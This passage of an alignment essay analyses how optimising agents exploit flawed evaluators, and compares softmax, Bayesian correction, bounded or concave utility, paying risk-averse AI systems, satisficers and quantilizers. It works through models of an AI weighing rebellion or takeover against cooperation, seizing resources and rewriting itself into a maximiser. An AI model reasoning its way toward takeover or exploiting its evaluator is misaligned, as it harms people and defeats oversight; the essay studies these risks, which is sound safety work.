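Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks value-child has a grader too. People do what feels like a good idea, and that feeling is a rating of a plan. Byrnes considers it almost a tautology that a mind works this way. He thinks the designs differ in whether the agent's world model includes its own evaluator and whether its plans aim at that evaluator's output. A hedonist thinks about how to have pleasant thoughts, and somebody who wants diamonds thinks about diamonds, but both choose the plan that feels best. Turner replied that he saw no disagreement. He objects to agents whose goal is the rating, but accepts that an agent may have a part that rates plans.

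Byrnes later raised an objection that is harder to settle. Suppose a woman builds an agent to make diamonds. Her idea of a diamond may differ from the grader's if she gives the agent a grader, or from the agent's own if she gets it to value diamonds directly. The agent may then produce something she would not call a diamond, and to her it will look as if the agent has exploited a loophole. The direct design seems free of this conflict only because the description leaves her out.

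One of Turner's readers replied that using a grader gives designers two gaps to worry about instead of one. The grader may be meant to rate the wrong thing, and its ratings may not match what it is meant to rate. Shah answered that the size of the gaps matters more than their number.

Shah also doubted that value-child can avoid having to defend his concepts against his own search. He imagined an agent that values diamonds, owns fleets of factories, and thinks of a process that saves energy but leaves impurities. At that scale, a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot, so the agent has a strong reason to ask how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Its search for efficiency has led it to borderline cases, where its concept of a diamond is least reliable. Turner replied that such an agent may come across a plan that exploits an error but would prefer not to, whereas a grader-optimizer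 looks for one. Shah then asked what standard makes it an error. A man who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds makes no mistake, by his own standard, when he deludes himself. If the standard is what the designers wanted, value-child's concepts can be wrong too.

Turner's defence of value-child also depends on his view that a value is a large collection of learned influences on decisions, which he calls *shards*. A man who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when he sees it or planning to get some when he is hungry. He would still value candy if he lost a few of them, so they needn't be perfect. They guide his search for plans rather than adding up to a score that he tries to maximise, and Turner argues that they therefore don't have to withstand a search directed at them.

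Another commenter thought this describes people acting out of habit better than people at their most effective. Suppose a pandemic closes the school and value-child goes to live with an indulgent grandmother on a tropical island. Without his friends and classrooms, he rarely meets the situations that used to trigger his good habits. To keep working, he has to recognise "working hard" as one of his goals and deliberately look for ways to achieve it. The commenter expects a mature, reflective agent to do this with all its values, combining them into an explicit goal that it then maximises. If it combines them badly, the original problem returns. Turner answers a similar worry by arguing that an agent that now cares about diamonds will foresee this danger and avoid changing itself in ways that lead to fewer diamonds. To do that, the agent would have to solve a version of the alignment problem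 for its future self.

### Ideas that fool the person who has them

Wei Dai pointed out that people already plan as Turner recommends. They consider few options and avoid thoughts they expect to regret, yet they still get scammed and join cults. Turner answered that most of these cases involve an adversary who has shaped an idea to win people over. Wei Dai replied that many strange religions and ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Such people are agents of the kind Turner describes, and their fairly limited search often turns up dangerous ideas. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a whole society does, perhaps in unfamiliar territory where dangerous ideas are more common.

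Turner said this raised his estimate of how common such ideas are. He maintained that people aren't trying to find them, and that an intelligent agent will want to come across fewer. Value-child differs from evaluation-child in this respect, but that doesn't establish how often value-child will go wrong. A reader writing as tailcalled gave an example in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, learns that surgery can treat certain conditions, and decides that he gets distracted in class because nobody has operated on his brain. He asks a friend to operate and dies. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake. To avoid it by reflection, value-child would have to know that his beliefs about surgery were poor, but the plan attracted him because he didn't know this.

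Turner also allows that one value can mislead another. For example, a person's taste for luxury might propose buying a golden laptop and stress that the purchase will stimulate the economy, to win over their altruism. He expects this to disappear in agents clever enough for their values to reach an open bargain.

Wei Dai also asked why hardening an evaluation should be hopeless when people rely on it all the time. Charitable funders, for example, read many proposals, some written to exploit them, so they check proposals more carefully. Turner agreed that funders should do this, because the world already contains people competing for status and power. But he argued that anyone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with agents whose only aim is a high rating from the funders.

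### Softening the maximum

A different commenter thought that real systems would never take a strict maximum. Small uncertainties compound as a planner looks further ahead, so its evaluations of distant outcomes are very noisy, and picking the highest one mostly selects for noise. A competent planner would use something closer to a *softmax*, which gives every option some chance of being chosen and better-rated options a greater one. The essay *we can do better than argmax* illustrates this with a choice of restaurant. Argmax goes to the best one every day, while softmax might go there 70% of the time, to the second best 20% and to the third best 5%. The rule is:

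P(option) ∝ exp(evaluation ÷ temperature)

A higher temperature spreads the choices more widely. The commenter added that when the distant future is so uncertain, plans for almost any goal will converge on gaining and keeping the power to act. Small faults in a utility function would then matter less, which he considered good news for alignment. His optimism seems misplaced, since an agent that gathers power whatever its goal is one of the things alignment researchers fear.

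Wei Dai replied with the example of an agent whose flawed utility function makes shutting down look far worse than staying on. If the agent evaluates staying on at 30 and shutting down at 10, a softmax with a temperature of 1 will choose to shut down about once in 485 million decisions. When evaluations are far apart compared with the temperature, softmax and argmax do nearly the same thing. The commenter objected that this example assumes the designers have already failed by giving the agent a bad utility function. Wei Dai still couldn't see which step of the usual argument changes when softmax replaces argmax.

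Softening the maximum makes the agent do worse in the running example. At a temperature of 1, each of the ten familiar plans has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, for a total of about 1,480. The million unfamiliar plans have an average weight of 12.2, for a total of 12.2 million. The agent therefore takes a familiar plan about once in 8,000 choices, and no other temperature gives the familiar plans a larger share. The plan it picks has an average evaluation of about 5 but an average true value of about 1, compared with 2.2 under strict maximising. A softmax over raw evaluations gives a noisy 5 the same weight as a certain 5, so it does not correct the agent's mistake.

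### What the planner has to know about itself

Vivek Hebbar, another of Turner's readers, suggested how an agent could coherently distrust its own evaluations. In his account, the agent's real aim is to maximise some ideal utility function, which its evaluator is meant to approximate. The evaluator can also rate the plan "search widely and take whatever I rate highest". If the agent knows that some plans would rate highly but do badly by the ideal function, its evaluator gives this search plan a low rating, and the agent doesn't carry it out. One reply was that people have no description of their own ideal utility function, so it is unclear what they would be approximating. Turner thinks no such function is needed, because an agent's values can guide its thinking without one.

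The agent in the running example can make Hebbar's comparison before it evaluates any new plans. Taking a familiar plan yields 5, while searching a million unfamiliar plans and taking the top-rated one yields 2.2 on average, so the agent should take a familiar plan. But it can calculate the 2.2 only if it knows how large its errors are. From past evaluations, it can tell that its ratings of unfamiliar plans have a standard deviation of about 2.24, but it can't tell from this alone how much of that spread comes from real differences between the plans. If it attributes all of the spread to real differences, it expects the search to yield 10.9.

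| Standard deviation the agent believes its errors have | What it expects from the search | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | Searches |
| 1 | 8.7 | Searches |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | Searches |
| 1.64 | 5.0 | Is indifferent |
| 2 (correct) | 2.2 | Takes a familiar plan |

The agent's belief about the standard deviation of its errors doesn't have to be exact, since any value between 1.64 and 2.24 leads to the right choice. But an agent that believes the value is 1.5, only a quarter too low, will run the search and take the overrated plan, however skilfully it reasons about its own planning.

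The Bayesian correction needs the same information. An agent that knows the size of its errors can skip the search, or run it and then shrink 10.9 to 2.2, and it will take a familiar plan either way. Skipping the search has an advantage when studying a plan could corrupt the agent's judgement, as with Turner's simulated superintelligence, because an agent that has been persuaded may no longer apply the correction. But to avoid such a plan, the agent must recognise the danger from a rough description, so it needs reliable knowledge of the kinds of plan that would fool it.

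Reflection also protects an agent only from what the agent itself counts as an error. The agent whose utility function scores glass at 100 and diamonds at 50 can compare planning methods carefully and correctly predict that a wide search leads to a reliable way of making glass, but it will count that as a success. Shah makes the same point with an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work instead of doing well at school. The child enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades fall. He has not deceived himself, and avoiding self-deception would only make him better at finding hard courses.

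Turner agrees that the values have to be good, and told one commenter that a value-child with bad values "will kill you". To instill good values, he suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, so that it comes to value them. Shah objected that designers can also make mistakes during training. If the model once shows them a picture of diamonds and they reward it because they think the diamonds are real, it may learn to value pictures, and a careful planner with that value will produce a great many of them.

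## The case that a bounded utility function removes the incentive

An agent that values pictures of diamonds is most dangerous if the millionth picture is worth as much to it as the first, because it always has a reason to make more. If its utility function is bounded, further pictures eventually add almost no utility, so it has little to gain by seizing factories or fighting the people who object. Its values are still wrong, but defenders of a bound expect the mistake to do less harm.

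### What a limit can do

A bounded utility function helps most clearly with long shots. Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 1% chance of producing an outcome worth 1,000 and otherwise produces nothing. The plan's expected utility is 10, so a maximiser prefers it to a sure 5. If no outcome can be worth more than 10, the plan's expected utility is at most 0.1 and the agent takes the sure 5. The score of 1,000 may have been a mistake, and the bound keeps one such mistake from outweighing everything else the agent knows. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions another reason to reject unbounded utility functions, which is that they cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

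Utility functions that level off can also favour balanced outcomes over extreme ones. Armstrong's robot originally stayed in the left square forever. He then changed its rewards so that each square gives less the longer the robot has spent there. After n turns in a square, the reward for the next turn there is 1 ÷ (ln n + 1), which is about 0.30 after ten turns, 0.18 after a hundred and 0.07 after a million. He also made the robot value later rewards a little less than earlier ones, so that it can't put off a move indefinitely. With these changes, the robot's best policy is to keep returning to both squares, as long as it assigns each reward some probability, however small.

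Armstrong thinks this explains much of the fear of Goodhart's law. People know that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both, yet in the toy examples, more of one thing can always make up for the loss of another. A reader objected that designers may struggle to work out how fast the returns should diminish. If an agent averages over several possible rates, the utility functions that level off most slowly will probably dominate the average, because they assign the most value to extreme outcomes.

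A utility function is *concave* if each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. An agent with such a function prefers a certain middling outcome to an even chance of a very good or a very bad one, because the step up from the middle adds less utility than the step down removes. An unfamiliar plan is usually more of a gamble than a familiar one, so a concave utility function might make the agent favour familiar plans.

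### Paying risk-averse AI systems

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, turns this dislike of gambles into a proposal for AI companies. The companies would train their systems to treat money and computing power as having diminishing value, and would then pay them for their work. A system that turned out to have the wrong goals could spend its pay on those goals, so it would have something to lose by rebelling. The utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend is

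u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. The function never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01, a system values $100 at 0.63 and $1,000 at 0.99995, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to it than $1,000.

In the main example, an AI system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is only a 51% chance humans will pay what they promise if it cooperates. The expected utility is 0.5 × 1 for rebellion and 0.51 × u(x) for an offer of x dollars, so the system cooperates if u(x) is more than about 0.98, which takes about $394. A system whose utility rises in proportion to its resources would want about 98% of the universe. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which a company could still afford for the work of a very capable system. The training can therefore miss its target by a wide margin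 and still make a deal possible.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because a system with a very high α would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. If a system thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, no offer will persuade it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the most powerful systems may be in this position, and they hope to make deals with earlier, weaker ones. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that such deals would remove the warning shots, because only systems too strong to stop would rebel. The reply was that companies could pay a weaker system to reveal its own misalignment, which would warn people just as well without doing damage.

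The proposal also depends on risk aversion carrying over from small gambles to enormous ones, because nobody can safely train a system by offering it a real chance of world domination. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes a first test, in which Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, was trained to choose cautiously when the stakes were low and then offered gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. It chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2.45% of the time before training and between 46% and 67% of the time afterwards, depending on the training method. Several other models showed similar effects. This is a large change, but even with the best method the model still rejected the safe option about a third of the time.

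Evaluation errors can also lead the system to break the deal. With such a utility function, its choice depends almost entirely on two probabilities that it has to estimate. Suppose it considers 1,000 schemes for taking over, each with a true 40% chance of success, and misjudges each by a normal error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The scheme it rates highest will appear to have about a 56% chance, which is higher than its 51% chance of being rewarded for cooperating. It will then rebel, even though cooperating was the better choice under its own utility function.

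### Squashing the evaluation

"Bound" can mean several changes to an agent, which have different effects. A designer could leave the agent's evaluations as they are and pass each one through a curve that levels off. With the curve 1 − exp(−evaluation ÷ 10), for example, no plan can score more than 1. The overrated plan in the running example falls from 10.9 to 0.66, and the familiar plans fall from 5 to 0.39.

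The maximiser still chooses the overrated plan. The curve is *strictly increasing*, meaning that a higher evaluation always gives a higher result, so it preserves the order of the plans. The maximiser uses only that order, so no curve of this kind can change which plan it chooses.

### Capping the evaluation

A hard cap is not strictly increasing. If the designer lowers every evaluation above 5 to exactly 5, the plan rated 10.9 no longer beats the familiar plans. But the roughly 12,700 unfamiliar plans with evaluations above 5 then tie with the ten familiar ones, and an agent that picks at random from the tied plans takes a familiar one about once in 1,270 choices. The tied unfamiliar plans have an average evaluation of 5.8 before the cap and an average true value of 1.2, so the agent gets about 1.2 on average.

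| Cap | Unfamiliar plans with the top score | Familiar plans with the top score | Average true value of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 8 | about 170 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | about 12,700 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 4 | about 36,800 | 10 | 1.0 |

A lower cap makes the result worse. Among plans that the agent evaluates with equal accuracy, a higher evaluation still suggests a better plan, and a cap discards that information. Turner makes a related point about graders whose scores stop at 1. Some good plans may get the full score, but he thinks many bad ones will too.

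A cap does help against rare, enormous errors. For example, a full search always picks the plan rated 1,000 but worth −100, while an agent with a cap of 5 picks it only about once in 12,700 choices. So whether a cap is worth having depends on how often the agent makes errors of that size.

The agent could also break ties in favour of familiar plans, and it would then get 5 every time. But most of the improvement would come from the tie-breaking rule. Whoever writes that rule has to know which plans the agent judges accurately, and an agent with that knowledge could lower its evaluations of the other plans without any cap.

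### Making the utility of outcomes concave

The third change uses the same kind of curve as squashing, but the agent applies it to the value of each possible outcome before averaging, instead of to the average. Suppose a plan will yield either 0 or 12, with equal chances, and the alternative is a sure 5. The plan's average is 6, and squashing gives 0.45 for the 6 and 0.39 for the 5, so the agent gambles. If the agent applies the curve to the outcomes instead, the 0 stays at 0 and the 12 becomes 0.70. Their average is 0.35, which is less than the 0.39 for the sure 5, so the agent takes the 5.

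For normally distributed beliefs, there is a simple formula. Let u(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), the function that Thornley and MacAskill use for wealth, and suppose the agent believes that a plan's value has mean m and variance v. The average of exp(−ax) is then exp(−am + a²v/2), so

expected utility = 1 − exp(−a(m − av/2))

This is the utility of getting m − av/2 for certain. The agent in effect subtracts av/2 from the plan's mean as a penalty for uncertainty, and the penalty grows with a.

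Suppose the agent in the running example believes that its top-rated plan is worth 10.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. It knows how large its errors are but has not shrunk the evaluation to account for them. The variance is 4, so the plan is worth 10.9 − 2a to the agent, which prefers a familiar plan once a is above about 2.9. A concave utility function can therefore lead an agent to reject its top-rated plan even when it has skipped the Bayesian correction.

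This defence depends on the agent knowing how uncertain it is. Suppose instead that the agent shrinks its evaluations but wrongly believes its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. It shrinks 10.9 to 8.7 and is left with a variance of only 0.2. It then values the plan at 8.7 − 0.1a and rejects it only if a is above about 37.

| What the agent believes about the top-rated plan | How large a must be for it to take a familiar plan |
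|---|---|
| Mean 2.2, variance 0.8 (correct) | Any value will do |
| Mean 10.9, variance 4 | Above 2.9 |
| Mean 8.7, variance 0.2 | Above 37 |
| Mean 10.9, variance 0 | No value is enough |

A concave utility function makes an agent risk-averse, but an agent that is certain of its mistaken evaluation sees no risk in acting on it. Concavity therefore does least to change the choices of the agents that most need protection.

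The penalty also does not grow with the evaluation. At a = 3, the agent that skips the correction subtracts 6 from its evaluation of every unfamiliar plan, whether that evaluation is 6 or 60. The expected error in this example is four fifths of the evaluation, so it grows as the search finds plans with higher evaluations. Among a billion unfamiliar plans, the highest evaluation would average about 13.6, and a would have to exceed 4.3.

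The drawback of these values of a is that the agent rejects options that are better on average. An agent with a = 3 would rather have a sure 0.24 than an even chance of 0 or any amount, however large. Even if its beliefs were correct, it would choose a sure 5 over a plan with a mean of 6 and a variance of 0.8.

This function is also bounded above but not below. With α = 0.01, Thornley and MacAskill's function gives a loss of $1,000 a utility of about −22,000, while no gain can be worth more than 1. A very bad outcome can therefore dominate the agent's choices even if it is extremely unlikely, or if the agent has misjudged how likely it is. Forethought gives the example of a risk-averse system whose only goal is human welfare, which might disobey an instruction that would almost certainly help people because of a tiny added risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct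 to rule out worse fates. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the system could use its pay to soften a catastrophe, which it values almost as much as preventing one, but they don't think this fully solves the problem. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

### Gaining certainty near the limit

A concave utility function can sometimes protect an agent from its wrong values. The agent that scores glass at 100 and real diamonds at 50 preferred a 60% chance of glass to a 90% chance of diamonds. With u(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), it chooses diamonds if a is above about 0.014, because the extra score for glass no longer makes up for the lower chance of success.

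If the agent then finds a way to make glass with a 95% chance of success, no value of a will make it choose diamonds, because glass is now both the higher-scoring outcome and the more likely one. As the utility function flattens, the agent's choice depends less on how high an outcome scores and more on how likely the agent is to achieve it, so the protection disappears when the agent becomes good enough at pursuing the wrong goal.

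The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar objection in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. An eleventh paperclip adds nothing, but the agent can never be completely sure that it has made ten. Suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to having ten paperclips and 0 to having fewer, and is 99.9% sure of its count. If building better instruments would raise this to 99.99%, it gains 0.0009 in expected utility by building them. The utility function gives it no reason to leave the materials for anyone else, so it builds the instruments and then looks for the next improvement. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*.

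A plan to take over the world may carry more risk than it removes. If the agent is already 99.9999% sure of its ten paperclips, and a takeover would succeed 99.9% of the time but destroy the paperclips if it failed, the agent will not attempt it. The bound matters here, because an unbounded agent might accept even a 1% chance of success for a large enough prize. But the bounded agent still prefers any improvement in its chances to none, so it could choose differently if it found a safer takeover plan or a way to gain resources without putting the paperclips at risk.

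Another reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that diminishing utility stops an agent from using up the world's resources to check a finished task. That is true only if the agent counts the resources as a loss. Diminishing utility makes extra paperclips worth less, but expected utility still rises in direct proportion to the probability of success. Raising the agent's confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth as much to it as raising it from 50% to 50.09%. If the utility function also subtracts utility for the materials and energy used, the agent will stop when the penalty for another check is larger than the expected gain. The designers then have to include everything they don't want the agent to use up, because it loses no utility by using anything they leave out.

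*Superintelligence 12* mentions other possible solutions, including risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Its readers suggested fixed limits on the energy an agent may use and the area it may affect, or letting it stop once it is about 95% certain. An agent that stops at that point is no longer maximising, because it turns down an available gain.

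Thornley and MacAskill consider a version of the certainty objection that applies to their paid AI systems. Suppose a system wants paperclips and spends its wages on making them. The long-run effects of that spending are unpredictable, so cooperating is also risky. A successful takeover would give the system control and make the future supply of paperclips more certain, which would appeal to a risk-averse system. They calculate that a slightly larger payment outweighs this appeal. Their answer, like the rest of the proposal, assumes that the takeover itself might well fail.

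### When the true utility is bounded as well

So far the limit has applied to the agent's own utility function. A separate hope is that if what people value has a limit, an agent that pursues a proxy can do them only limited harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model that has become a standard way to study this. In the model, the state of the world consists of several attributes that people value, such as health or beauty, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

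Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 4, 4, 5 and 5, a total of 18, and none can fall below 0. The system can raise revenue and engagement to 5 without reducing anything else, which brings the total to its maximum of 20. To raise the proxy further, it has to reduce diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at 0, a total of about 14.1.

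Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is general. If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of them slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the best one for the robot.

This result requires the proxy to be continuous and strictly increasing, but the proxy can be bounded. If the designers replace it with 1 − exp(−proxy), the robot ends up in the same place. The result also makes Armstrong's example less reassuring. His robot returned to both squares because both rewards were already among the possibilities it considered. Diminishing returns lead an agent to spread its effort over the things it counts, but it still drives the things it leaves out to their minimum.

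Diminishing returns can even add to the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which the robot can make people arbitrarily badly off, provided that the neglected attributes can fall far enough. One such condition is that people's own utility has diminishing returns in every attribute. They then gain less and less from the attributes the robot increases, until those gains no longer make up for what it takes away.

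A bounded true utility appears to escape the theorem about unlimited harm. The theorem relies on a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, that going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of utility. If the true utility has a floor, no state can be worse than that floor, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

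Neth shows that proxies still fail even when utility is bounded. In one of his examples, people care about happiness x and beauty y, the true utility is x + y, and the feasible states are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither value below 0. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone pushes x to 4.25 and y to 0. If people started at 3 and 3, their total falls from 6 to 4.25. Neth then passes the true utility through a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The total of 6 becomes 0.998 and 4.25 becomes 0.986. The loss now looks small, but the robot leaves people with the same happiness and beauty as it did without the sigmoid, and they would still have preferred it to do nothing.

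He therefore proposes two conditions that a bound cannot affect. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state that is best by the true utility, at least one attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to a best state. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Since maximising the proxy drives that attribute to its minimum, people end up worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

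Actual Balance depends only on which states are better or worse, so it still holds after any strictly increasing transformation of the true utility, including one that makes that utility bounded. Squashing the agent's evaluations was useless for the same reason. Neth thinks the condition is plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, but it does not always hold. For example, if people start with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, the robot's pursuit of its narrow goal benefits them by raising their total from 4 to 4.25. Neth's results also describe only where the process ends, so they don't show how quickly the harm arrives.

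The theorem does not apply to a proxy with a hard cap, because a capped proxy is not strictly increasing. If the robot in Neth's example gains nothing from happiness above 3, it cannot raise its score by leaving a state with 3 units each of happiness and beauty. But a state with 3 units of happiness and no beauty has the same score, so the robot has no reason to prefer either state. Which one it chooses depends on how it breaks ties, as with the 12,700 plans.

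In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a model in which the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. A highly capable agent maximises a fixed proxy and breaks ties without regard to the true reward. They compare it with an agent that knows nothing about its environment, which does little good but also little harm. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, just falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the values of these two cases.

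Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

D = t log₂(t ÷ q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − q))

Here t is the threshold and q is roughly the true reward from maximising an arbitrary goal. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If p is small, the designers have to describe many acceptable outcomes, because most will be impossible in the agent's actual environment.

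With t = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the designers must supply at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 0.3 megabytes, far less than developers already use to train AI systems. For an agent that maintains a company's software, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In a second version, outcomes fall into groups with the same value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information could still be enormous. People's judgements about similar outcomes are probably related in more complex ways than this, and Marklund and colleagues leave open how much that would reduce the information needed.

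## The case for giving up full maximisation

If designers cannot supply that much information about what they want, they could instead limit how hard the agent searches. The Bayesian correction and the bounded utility function both try to make the agent's evaluations safe to maximise, but the agent still picks the highest-rated plan from an enormous set. Critics of these approaches think no such fix will be good enough, because the search will also find plans for which the fix fails.

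### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky calls his version of this argument Goodhart's Curse. Designers have true values V and give an agent a utility function U that approximates them. The agent can exploit a loophole in U without being hostile, because loopholes are among the places where U is highest. A more powerful agent searches more plans, so it can find smaller faults.

The obvious repair, having the agent treat U as its current estimate of a target T, only brings U closer to T as the agent learns. The designers define T by some procedure for learning what people value, and any gap between T and V remains however much the agent learns. Suppose they define T by reference to human brains. At first the agent is cautious only because it knows little about brains, so it treats people's protests as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that T, as written, is highest when people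 receive heroin. Shouts of "stop" no longer change its estimate, because it already knows everything that T depends on.

Yudkowsky expects extra caution to run into similar trouble. An agent whose doubts about T can never be resolved cannot learn from protests either. An agent cautious enough to allow for every possible error may never act, which would tempt its programmers to switch off the caution in cases that look safe. The search would then find the mistakes in how they defined those cases.

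He grants that nobody has yet stated convincingly when the curse applies. With normal distributions like those of the million unfamiliar plans, choosing the plan with the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. He also expects any rule for limiting the search to have loopholes of its own. But he thinks "mild optimisation" addresses the problem directly, because a rule that works most of the time would keep most small faults from becoming large ones.

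### An evaluation that has to survive every plan

If an agent checks every possible sequence of actions over many years, its evaluation rule will rate some of them too highly. Argmax picks out exactly those plans, so the rule has to be right even on the worst possible input. If the agent considers a handful of ordinary plans, the rule only needs to be right about plans of that kind. Turner accepts that an agent choosing between everyday plans loses nothing by checking one more, because it can ignore the new plan if it is no better.

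Turner considers several rules for rating plans by the diamonds they produce, and describes how each could fail. A panel of enhanced humans could study each plan for 5,000 years, but some plan would impair their thinking and make them report a huge number. A formula that counts diamond crystals a century from now might favour a temporary heap of diamonds, or a plan about which the world model is badly wrong. A humanlike concept of "diamond" might respond most strongly to something that isn't a diamond. The designers could give the lowest score to every plan that looks suspicious, but they would then need a way to recognise every dangerous plan, which is the problem they started with. Turner expects the same difficulty with goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers, so he attributes it to the search for the highest-rated plan rather than to the complexity of human values.

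Such a test would also set one part of the system against another, as in the grader designs that Turner criticises. Even if the test never failed, the system would spend computing power attacking and defending itself.

A very restrictive rule can still be safe to maximise. If it lists a few approved plans and gives every other plan the lowest score, the search has no errors to exploit. In the running example, an agent with a list of the ten familiar plans gets 5 every time. But it can never find a plan its designers haven't already approved, and most alternatives to argmax are meant to give the agent more freedom.

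### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose evaluation reaches a set threshold. Its results depend on which acceptable plan it takes. With a threshold of 5, an agent that checks the familiar plans first stops there and gets 5. An agent that picks at random from all the acceptable plans gets about 1.2, the same as the maximiser with its evaluations capped at 5. Turner worries that when the threshold is high, many of the acceptable plans will involve building a dangerous superintelligence to do the work.

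In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong considers a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, whereas Bostrom's bounded maximiser would keep recounting them. But if a satisficer can rewrite itself, an easy way to reach its target is to become a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as a satisficer by the satisficer's own measure.

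One of Armstrong's readers gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, but can turn them down to get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten, and so expects 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

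Other readers objected that a satisficer already on course for its target has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong answered that doing so would also satisfy it and could be simpler than carrying out a complicated strategy of its own. This shows that a satisficer would accept the change, but not that it would prefer the change to other acceptable plans. The danger depends on how often becoming a maximiser is the easiest or only acceptable option.

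A target for expected utility also permits gambles that will almost certainly fail. A chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it passes a threshold of nine. The designers could count at most nine paperclips in each outcome before averaging, but Armstrong points out that such an agent is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. A later proposal, *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, has the agent make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. Overshooting then counts as a failure, so the agent has no reason to use a helper that would produce as much as possible.

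### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a more precise alternative to satisficing. It works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution, which gives each plan a probability. This could be the probability that a person would choose the plan.
2. Rank the plans by their evaluations.
3. Keep the highest-rated plans that together make up a fraction q of the trusted probability.
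4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 10% of what a person might do. It copies the trusted distribution when q is 1, and becomes a maximiser over the plans in that distribution as q approaches 0. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would probably not cause one on purpose, because traders seldom do.

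Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Plans above the cutoff have Q(a) = D(a)/q, because the agent has discarded the rest of the probability and scaled up what remains. A plan at the cutoff gets at most that much, and plans below it get 0. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. If c(a) is the harm done by plan a, and harm is never negative, then

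Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The proof doesn't assume that the evaluations are accurate. Even if an enemy had chosen the evaluation errors to do as much damage as possible, the expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would be at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. The designers can therefore use a rule that misjudges some plans, as long as the trusted distribution is rarely harmful.

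No method with the same guarantee gets a higher average evaluation than a quantilizer. All the harm could lie in a single plan, so a method that covers every possible kind of harm must keep the probability of each plan a at or below D(a)/q. Within that limit, a method gets the highest average evaluation by giving the top-rated plans as much probability as it can, as a quantilizer does.

### The choice of q and of the trusted distribution

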